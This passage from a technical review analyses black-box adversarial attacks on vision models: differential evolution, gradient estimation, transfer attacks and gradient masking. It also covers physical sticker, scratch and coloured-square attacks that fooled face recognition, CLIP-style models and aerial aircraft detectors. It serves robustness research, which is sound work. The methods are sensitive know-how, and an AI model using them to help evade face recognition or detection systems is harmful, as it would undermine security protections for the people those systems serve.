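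None of these newer comparisons includes DE, and Sparse-RS is probably a better example of derivative-free search than DE at 20 or 50 pixels. At one pixel, a gradient could save many queries but would probably not raise the success rate much on CIFAR-10. Morshed and colleagues list a hybrid one-pixel attack, RISOPA, that combines gradient hints with evolutionary search and is 57 times faster than DE.

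### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker with score-based access can also estimate the gradient and then proceed as in a white-box attack. ZOO, published in 2017, does this one coordinate at a time. It raises a pixel value slightly, lowers it slightly, and divides the difference between the two scores by the distance between the two pixel values. To save queries, it updates only a random selection of coordinates in each step.

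Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the pixels at once. The attack adds random noise patterns $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$ to the image and averages them, weighted by the scores $f$ they produce:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x+\sigma\xi_i)\,\xi_i$$

Roith and colleagues show that with many samples and a small noise level $\sigma$, this average approaches the true gradient. SPSA is similar, but its noise patterns consist of +1s and −1s, and it queries the model on both sides of the image:

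$$\hat g = \frac{f(x+\sigma v) - f(x-\sigma v)}{2\sigma}\,v, \qquad v_j \in \{-1,+1\}$$

Bandit methods start each gradient estimate from the previous one, because the gradient changes little between successive steps. They also assume that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate.

When these estimates use $N$ random patterns, each added to and subtracted from the image, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{N/(N+n)}$, where a perfect match would give 1. Fifty patterns take 100 queries and give a cosine of 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on a 224×224 photograph. The CIFAR-10 figure is still about seven times the cosine expected from a random direction, and the errors partly cancel over many steps.

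Croce and colleagues compared attacks using estimated and exact gradients under an L0 limit. With 50 pixels on ImageNet and at most 10,000 queries, PGD₀ raised VGG-16's error to 61.4% with estimated gradients, against 87.0% with exact ones. JSMA-CE, which changes the pixels where the gradient is largest, did better with estimated gradients (49.6%) than with exact ones (42.6%), possibly because noisy samples average the slope over a wider area and so predict the effect of a large colour change better than the exact slope at one point. Sparse-RS, which does not estimate gradients, beat both attacks by a wide margin.

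Gradient estimation is better suited to L∞ attacks, but even there a search that uses the scores directly often outperforms it. CMA-ES beat NES in earlier comparisons. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) cites a particle swarm attack, in which every candidate moves towards the best positions found so far. The attack reportedly succeeded on 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images with fewer queries than ZOO. Zarzecki and Arabas consider the effect of the optimiser on score-based attacks under-explored.

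### Attacking a substitute model

Transfer attacks need no queries to the target during the search. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, attacks it with exact gradients, and submits the resulting image to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistake.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested how often adversarial examples transfer between two handwritten-digit networks, one of them adversarially trained. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the ordinary network, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made for the adversarially trained one. These were L∞ attacks, which changed every pixel.

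Attacks that change a few pixels transfer less reliably between networks. Modas and colleagues tested how well SparseFool's perturbations transferred between three ImageNet networks. The perturbations had fooled the network they were designed for on every image.

| Attack made for | Success on VGG-16 | Success on ResNet-101 | Success on DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
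| ResNet-101 | 25.3% | 100% | 12.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.2% | 17.5% | 100% |

Later work disagrees about how well sPGD transfers. Zhong and Liu describe its transfer success as high, while *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) counts it among the gradient-based methods that transfer poorly, and favours training a separate network to generate the changes. As already seen, one-pixel changes rarely transfer.

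Using a substitute to choose which pixels to try first can still save queries. *GreedyPixel* (2025) ranks the pixels by the substitute's gradient and then tests changes to them on the target, one pixel at a time. It never revises the order, which can weaken the attack. In 20-pixel attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that GreedyPixel left 48% to 69% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left 6% to 18%.

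### Gradient masking

A gradient attack can fail even when adversarial examples are close by, because the gradient doesn't help find them. This is called gradient masking. If a defence rounds every pixel value to one of six levels before classification, a tiny change to the image has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves from its starting point. A slightly larger change can still push values to the next level and alter the label. Other defences mask the gradient with randomness, or by making the network so confident that its gradients round to zero in floating-point arithmetic.

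A black-box attack that is stronger than a white-box attack is a symptom of gradient masking, since a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes an early case in which networks trained on fast gradient sign examples resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences that had appeared to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six completely and the seventh partly. Where a defence contained a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding, the attack ran that step normally but ignored it when computing the gradient. In the same year, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to show that several defences were much weaker than they had appeared under gradient attacks. The failure of these defences changed how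 researchers test new ones.

A network can also learn to resist one particular attack. Zhong and Liu tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on examples from PGD₀. When the attacks could change 20 pixels, PGD₀ left the network's accuracy at 56.0%, but Sparse-RS reduced it to 2.9%. The networks they trained against their own attack, sPGD, are more robust, but testing them with gradient attacks still overestimates their robustness. On these networks, the pixels ranked highest by gradient tended to be worse choices than lower-ranked ones.

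AutoAttack, a standard test suite that Croce and Hein released in 2020, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one uses gradients to look for the smallest successful change, and the fourth is Square Attack, a random search with coloured squares. A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. Masking gradients doesn't stop Square Attack, so it exposes many defences that would otherwise look strong. Zhong and Liu built a similar suite for L0 limits, sparse-AutoAttack, from Sparse-RS and the two versions of sPGD, but neither suite includes DE.

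### MoCo-EA on masked gradients

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, gave a genetic algorithm access to gradients. It keeps 30 candidates and differs from an ordinary genetic algorithm mainly in its crossover. Instead of mixing two parents $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ pixel by pixel, it connects them with a curve:

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2\,\delta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\delta_c + t^2\,\delta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

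The control point $\delta_c$ starts halfway between the parents. Five gradient steps then bend the curve towards changes that increase the model's loss, and the best points on each half become the children.

Kim and colleagues compared the method with gradient attacks on adversarially trained ResNet-50s and on networks that round their input to six levels. The L∞ limit was 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 tests used only images that were correctly classified before the attack.

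| Success rate | Images | PGD | AutoAttack | MoCo-EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8,703 | 39.6% | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded input | 7,510 | 13.5% | 0.0% | 53.8% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 100 | 38% | 38% | 47% |
| ImageNet, rounded input | 100 | 17% | 17% | 32% |

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, MoCo-EA led AutoAttack by about 17 images out of 8,703. Its lead on ImageNet is larger, but the sample is small, and an adaptive version of AutoAttack reached 43%.

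The results on rounded input are much less impressive than they look. AutoAttack's 0.0% is probably a fault in the run, since its Square Attack component needs no gradient and even PGD, with almost no gradient to follow, succeeded on 13.5% of the images. PGD's figure is therefore close to what random noise achieves. MoCo-EA's crossover also relies on the gradient. If the gradient is zero, the control point stays where it started and the curve becomes a straight line between the parents, which leaves an ordinary derivative-free search. MoCo-EA's 53.8% is good evidence that such a search can expose gradient masking, but it doesn't establish an advantage for the curves, because the only other derivative-free attack in the table is the one inside AutoAttack. The rounding also gives some real protection, since most changes of 8 leave a value at the same level.

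Kim and colleagues report query counts for a separate test on undefended networks, again under the L∞ limits. On CIFAR-10, MoCo-EA succeeded on every image with an average of 628 queries, while an ordinary genetic algorithm succeeded on 93.3% with 12,329. On an ImageNet vision transformer, MoCo-EA succeeded on every image with 375 queries, while the genetic algorithm succeeded on 83.3% with 16,446. All the success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so the test probably used 30 images.

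These counts exclude backward passes. A first generation takes 375 forward passes and the equivalent of 225 backward ones, which together equal about 825 forward passes. A 40-step PGD run takes the equivalent of 120. MoCo-EA therefore needs far less compute than a gradient-free genetic algorithm, but more than the gradient attack it would supplement.

### What a failed DE attack shows

DE doesn't use gradients, so masked gradients can't explain its failure to find an adversarial example, but flat scores can, because DE can't rank candidates that score the same. Scores are flat when rounding the input turns many different candidates into the same image, or when the model returns a probability of exactly 1 for the true class on every candidate. A defence that masks gradients may therefore hinder DE too, though usually less than it hinders gradient-based attacks.

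A failed DE attack is stronger evidence of robustness under some perturbation limits than others. With one pixel on CIFAR-10, failure is fairly strong evidence that the image has no one-pixel adversarial example, provided the run was long enough, because much more thorough searches find very few more. Under an L∞ limit, failure is weak evidence because CMA-ES often succeeds where DE fails, as it did on the CapsNet. Robustness under one limit also does not imply robustness under another. Vargas and Su point out that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

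A successful DE attack is easier to interpret than a failed one because it proves that the model has a weakness, whatever the gradient attacks found. If DE succeeds on many images where PGD failed under the same limit, the tester should suspect masked gradients or a badly configured gradient attack, and repeat the white-box test before trusting its result. Proving robustness requires either a mathematical certificate that no permitted change can alter the label or a search that tries every permitted change.

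## Searching over patches, stickers and other image changes described by few numbers

DE remains in use where a few numbers describe the whole image change, even if that change covers hundreds of pixels. Suppose a tester pastes a sticker $s$ onto a photograph $x$ and searches only over the parameters $\theta$ that fix its position and angle:

$$x' = (1-M(\theta))\odot x + M(\theta)\odot s(\theta)$$

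The mask $M$ is 1 on the pixels that the sticker covers and 0 elsewhere. White-box access gives the derivative of the model's output with respect to each pixel, but a gradient search also requires the derivative of the pixels with respect to $\theta$. This second derivative is often hard to obtain, because the program that draws the image rounds positions to whole pixels, as in the one-pixel attack, and some positions are forbidden. DE doesn't use either derivative, so it only requires drawing the image and querying the model.

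| Image change | Numbers per candidate |
|---|---|
| Sticker with a fixed pattern | 2 |
| Rectangle copied from another image | 4 |
| Straight scratch in one colour | 7 |
| Curved scratch in one colour | 10 |
| Square patch of 16 freely coloured pixels | 50 |
| Four coloured squares on each of four aircraft | about 80 |
| Picture drawn by a generator network | 80 or 100 |

Many of these experiments test whether models withstand changes to real objects, where an exact pixel pattern rarely survives printing and photography.

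### Stickers on faces

*Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) tested face-recognition models with ordinary colourful stickers. The sticker's pattern is fixed, so each candidate consists only of a rotation angle and an index into a list of allowed positions. The list excludes positions on the eyes, mouth and other facial features. In untargeted attacks, the fitness is at first the probability the model assigns to the correct person. Once another person's probability comes close, the search concentrates on closing the gap between the two.

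Before designing the search, Wei and colleagues tried every allowed position on 2,000 faces. Among faces with at least one successful position, about 97% had their successful positions in clusters, usually just one. Their region-based DE exploits this clustering. It generates some challengers by best/1 mutation with F = 0.5. For the others, it takes the best current candidates, tests the eight positions around each, and uses the best neighbour as the challenger.

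The table gives untargeted success rates for one sticker on three models, with 120 candidates and at most 30 generations. The last column counts successful searches only.

| | FaceNet | SphereFace | CosFace | Average queries, FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DE | 29.0% | 21.9% | 31.8% | 1,107 |
| DE with the changing fitness | 42.0% | 34.4% | 38.1% | 764 |
| DE with the neighbour search | 54.8% | 41.7% | 55.6% | 871 |
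| DE with both | 76.3% | 64.1% | 69.8% | 478 |
| Every position at 30 angles | 79.5% | 67.3% | 73.9% | 11,640 |

The full method comes within about four percentage points of the exhaustive search. Plain DE missed most of the vulnerable faces, although it had only two numbers to optimise. A likely cause is that one of those numbers is an index into a list of positions. If the list runs row by row, a point and the one directly below it may be a hundred entries apart, and adding half of that difference to an index moves the sticker halfway across the face. The neighbour search avoids this because it steps in two dimensions. Separate x and y coordinates might have helped plain DE just as much.

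Plain DE may have done worse than random sampling, which Wei and colleagues did not test. If 0.1% of all placements fool the model, 3,600 random placements have a 97% chance of including at least one that does. A full DE run tries about as many placements.

Wei and colleagues then pasted real stickers on nine people and filmed them turning their heads. The models misidentified the people in 82% to 98% of the frames, depending on the person and the model. The search had simulated how the sticker bends to fit the face, and without this simulation the range was 33% to 60%. The digital search had probably already succeeded for these people, so the figures measure how well a successful digital attack carries over to a real sticker, not how often the attack works.

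Adversarial training helped mainly against the sticker used in training. It lowered the attack's success rate on FaceNet from 76% to 60% when training used the same sticker as the attack, but only to 74% when training used a different one.

DE can also search over the shape of the change. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) uses DE to attack face recognition in near-infrared light. Each candidate contains the positions of several patches and the corner points of their outlines, which are connected by a smooth curve.

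### Scratches

Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, drew thin scratches on images. A straight scratch needs two end points and a colour. A curved one follows a Bézier curve, which three points and a weight $W$ define:

$$B(t)=\frac{(1-t)^2P_0+2t(1-t)W P_1+t^2P_2}{(1-t)^2+2t(1-t)W+t^2},\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The curve runs from $P_0$ to $P_2$ and bends towards $P_1$, more strongly for larger $W$. Small changes in these numbers can move the whole scratch.

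For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the search maximised

$$\log h_t(x') - 50\,\log h_c(x'),$$

where $h_t$ and $h_c$ are the probabilities of the target class and the true class. The factor of 50 makes lowering the true class's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 worth as much as multiplying the target's by 360, so the search first moves away from the true class and only later towards the target. On ImageNet, targeted searches failed to converge. Jere and colleagues therefore ran untargeted ones that maximised the entropy of the output, which is highest when all classes are equally probable.

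The DE variant was rand/1/bin with F = 0.8 and CR = 0.7. On CIFAR-10 it used 50 candidates for 50 generations. The success rates are for ResNet-50 networks.

| Scratches | CIFAR-10 targeted, curved | CIFAR-10 targeted, straight | ImageNet untargeted, curved | ImageNet untargeted, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3% | 61.1% | – | – |
| 2 | 86.5% | 75.4% | 70% | 33% |
| 3 | 92.1% | 83.3% | 73% | 42% |

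A single curve covered about 4% of a CIFAR-10 image, or 42 pixels. Describing those pixels one by one would take 210 numbers instead of ten.

On a CIFAR-10 VGG-16, an attack with one curve succeeded on 75.8% of images within 2,500 queries. The baseline, the one-pixel attack, succeeded on 5.6% with 20,000 queries, which matches the targeted rate that Su and colleagues published. But the curve changed about 39 pixels, so the comparison is better evidence about the size of the change than about the search.

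The much higher success rates in the abstract, 98.8% on ImageNet and 97.2% on CIFAR-10, come from CMA-ES, which optimised the pixel values of four curves at fixed positions. It could choose values outside the valid range, so an ordinary image file could not store the result. With valid colours, CMA-ES succeeded only about 2% of the time, and Jere and colleagues switched to DE. This is weak evidence for DE over CMA-ES, because DE could also move the scratch, which may explain the improvement better than the change of optimiser.

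When Jere and colleagues let DE also choose colours outside the valid range, its success rate fell from 66.3% to 52.2% with one curve and from 92.1% to 75.8% with three. Every valid scratch was still permitted, so a perfect search would have done at least as well as before. DE did worse because it had to cover a wider range with the same kind of search.

A 3×3 median filter restored the correct label for all the scratched ImageNet images tested and 48% of the CIFAR-10 images. A straight line one pixel wide fills at most three of the nine values in a window, too few to set the median. JPEG compression restored none of the ImageNet labels. These tests applied the filter after the attack, so they don't measure how well the filter resists a search that queries the filtered model. Jere and colleagues also misled Microsoft's image-captioning service with scratches and reported the weakness to the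 company.

### Patches on different architectures

Chen and colleagues also attacked newer architectures with DevoPatch, their label-only method that shrinks a rectangle copied from another picture. In untargeted attacks, the average patch covered 10.0% of the image on the ResNet-152, 13.8% on a vision transformer and 14.8% on an MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolutions nor attention. One network of each type is too few to conclude that the newer designs generally need larger patches.

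The strongest baseline in targeted attacks chose its patches from a prepared dictionary of textures. Against the ResNet, it succeeded on 82% of images, while DevoPatch succeeded on 100% with a tenth as many queries on average. But DevoPatch starts from a real picture of the target class, which gives it an advantage.

When Chen and colleagues used the L2 distance as the fitness instead of the number of changed pixels, the average untargeted patch on the ResNet grew from 10.0% to 11.2% of the image. They suggest that the L2 distance draws the patch towards places where the two pictures already look alike, and that the search gets stuck there.

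### Few-pixel attacks on CLIP and similar models

CLIP and related multimodal models classify a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the best match. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) attacked four of these models (CLIP, ALIGN, AltCLIP and GroupViT) by changing 4, 9 or 16 pixels. For comparison, they also attacked two ordinary classifiers, ResNet-50 and VAN. They used 100 correctly classified ImageNet pictures per model.

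Each scattered pixel takes five numbers, as in the one-pixel attack, so 16 of them need 80. If the pixels form a square, row, column or diagonal, the candidate stores only one position and 16 colours, which takes 50 numbers. The fitness is the margin between the desired class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

The search differs from standard DE in its crossover and selection. Mutation is best/1 with F = 0.55. Exponential crossover at CR = 0.8 copies only about five numbers from each mutant. Selection pools the 300 parents with their 300 trials and keeps the best 300, so a trial can replace any worse parent, not just its own. A full run takes 30,000 queries.

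Scattered pixels were usually the most effective change against CLIP, AltCLIP and GroupViT, which process images with vision transformers. In targeted attacks on CLIP, the success rate rose from 50% with four pixels to 68% with 16. ALIGN, which uses a convolutional network, was most vulnerable to square patches. A 4×4 patch, covering less than 0.02% of the image, succeeded in 74% of targeted attacks and 99% of untargeted ones.

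The 99% success rate is due more to the patch than to differential evolution, since random patches with the same number of queries succeeded on about 85% of the images. Random search did much worse with scattered pixels, and on the transformer-based models the best DE attacks beat every random baseline.

Botocan and colleagues suggest that scattered pixels disturb more of the pieces a transformer cuts the image into, while a compact patch can fill a convolutional filter. The search itself may explain part of ALIGN's result. Any 4×4 patch is also a permitted set of 16 separate pixels, so a perfect search over scattered pixels would do at least as well as one over patches. The actual scattered-pixel search did worse on ALIGN, so DE missed successful changes in the longer encoding.

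The ordinary classifiers were harder to fool. Even the best targeted attacks succeeded at most 45% of the time on ResNet-50 and 25% on VAN. Botocan and colleagues see a possible trade-off between robustness and the ability to handle new tasks. A simpler explanation is that the multimodal models were less accurate. They classified only 32% to 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 80% for ResNet-50 and VAN, so even their correct predictions may have been closer to a decision boundary.

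### Many aircraft in one image

An object detector returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used DE in *ColorFD* to test whether small coloured squares can hide aircraft from detectors for aerial images. Each aircraft gets four squares, and DE searches over their positions and colours. Each square is described by five numbers, so an image with four aircraft, the average in the test set, requires 80 numbers.

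ColorFD uses a form of rand-to-best/1 mutation:

$$v_i=x_{r_1}+F\,(x_{\text{best}}-x_i)+F\,(x_{r_2}-x_{r_3})$$

This version measures the distance to the best candidate from the parent $x_i$ rather than, as is usual, from the starting point $x_{r_1}$, so a mutant that starts near the best candidate can overshoot it.

Guo and colleagues identify two difficulties for DE when an image contains several aircraft. A single score for the whole image doesn't show which aircraft a candidate has concealed, and a search over the full area of every aircraft has too many possibilities. To address the first difficulty, they calculate a separate fitness for each aircraft, equal to the highest confidence of any detection that still matches it, and add these to get the total fitness.

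Suppose the detector's confidences for two aircraft are 0.9 and 0.2 with the parent's squares, and 0.3 and 0.9 with the trial's. Ordinary DE rejects the trial because its total is higher, at 1.2 against 1.1. ColorFD copies the trial's squares for the first aircraft into the parent, which lowers the total to 0.5 if the aircraft don't affect each other. Each such exchange takes another detector query. Guo and colleagues did not test DE without this step, so its contribution is unknown.

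For the second problem, ColorFD first slides a coloured square over each aircraft and records how far the detector's confidence falls. It then restricts the squares to the areas where the confidence fell most. Guo and colleagues call this finite-difference guidance, but it does not give DE a gradient.

The table gives the share of 407 aircraft that each detector missed. Bbox-Att is an earlier DE patch attack, and BADEI is a white-box attack.

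| | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Random noise | 7.1% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| Bbox-Att | 43.5% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| BADEI | 77.2% | 77.6% | 94.8% |
| ColorFD without guidance | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
| ColorFD with guidance | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |

The guidance added 7.4 and 8.9 percentage points on the two YOLO models but subtracted 6.9 on Faster R-CNN. The gains overstate its value, because the guided version also used many more queries. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, and Guo and colleagues suspect that its final scores don't indicate the sensitive areas well. The guidance also had little room to improve results on Faster R-CNN, because the unrestricted search already hid 95% of the aircraft and a restriction can only remove possible solutions.

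Another form of guidance combines the sensitive areas of many similar aircraft into one map, so the search doesn't have to probe each aircraft. On 306 twin-engine jets, it improved on the unguided version by 4.9, 3.6 and 2.0 points for the three detectors. But the map was made from the same 306 jets, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

Guo and colleagues also stuck coloured paper on four metal model aircraft, and YOLOv5u missed all of them. The camera stayed in one place, and they expect the effect to weaken if the viewpoint or scale changes. They report that DE's results varied between runs and that some images needed several attempts.

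### Related attacks that use genetic algorithms

*ColorFD* and the sticker attacks start their search from an existing photograph. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) instead searches the latent space of an image generator. Each candidate is a list of numbers that the generator turns into a picture, with 100 numbers for a handwritten digit and 80 for a CIFAR-10 object. The paper uses a genetic algorithm rather than DE. The algorithm picks parents in small tournaments, exchanges blocks of numbers between them and adds normally distributed noise.

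The better of their two fitness functions for digits was

$$f_2=\big(1-(p_1-p_2)\big)+\big(1-p_k\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest class probabilities and $p_k$ is the probability of the class that the generator was asked to draw. The first part rewards indecision, the second a low score for the intended class. Together they can prefer indecision to error. A certain but wrong prediction scores 1, while an even split between the right class and a wrong one scores 1.5.

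Nesmachnow and Toutouh report success rates of up to 35% for digits and 75% for objects, but these are not comparable with the rates for other attacks. The 35% is a share of 1.5 million pictures generated during the searches, so many near-copies of one success can raise it. They also count pictures as attacks when the top two classes are almost tied. There is no original image and no limit on the change, so a picture meant as a 4 may simply look like a 9. They require that people still recognise the intended class, but the fitness function cannot check this.

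*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents CoEvoAttack, which combines a genetic algorithm with gradient steps, so it is neither DE nor derivative-free. It attacks vision-language models, which can caption a picture, find objects in it and name them, and tries to make a model mistake one object for another in four such tasks at once. The genetic algorithm keeps nine image changes, limited to the object's box and to 32 levels per colour value, and the gradient steps improve each one. A second population holds nine numerical representations of text close in meaning to the original class, and the search pushes the image away from them. Each image change has one variable per colour value in the box, so the search is not over few numbers either.

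On Florence-2, CoEvoAttack had an average success rate of 69.8% across the four tasks and succeeded on all four for 44.3% of images, compared with 54.4% and 24.6% for PGD. When Lin and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm for the image changes with DE, the average was almost unchanged at 69.3%, but success on all four tasks fell to 39.1%. Since the attack also used gradients to update the candidates, this result is weak evidence of how DE would perform alone.

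Lin and colleagues offer a theorem to support using a population, but it shows only that several random starts are more likely than one to reach a region of strong attacks. The same is true of separate gradient runs that never exchange information, so PGD with nine random starts would be a fairer baseline than the single run they used.
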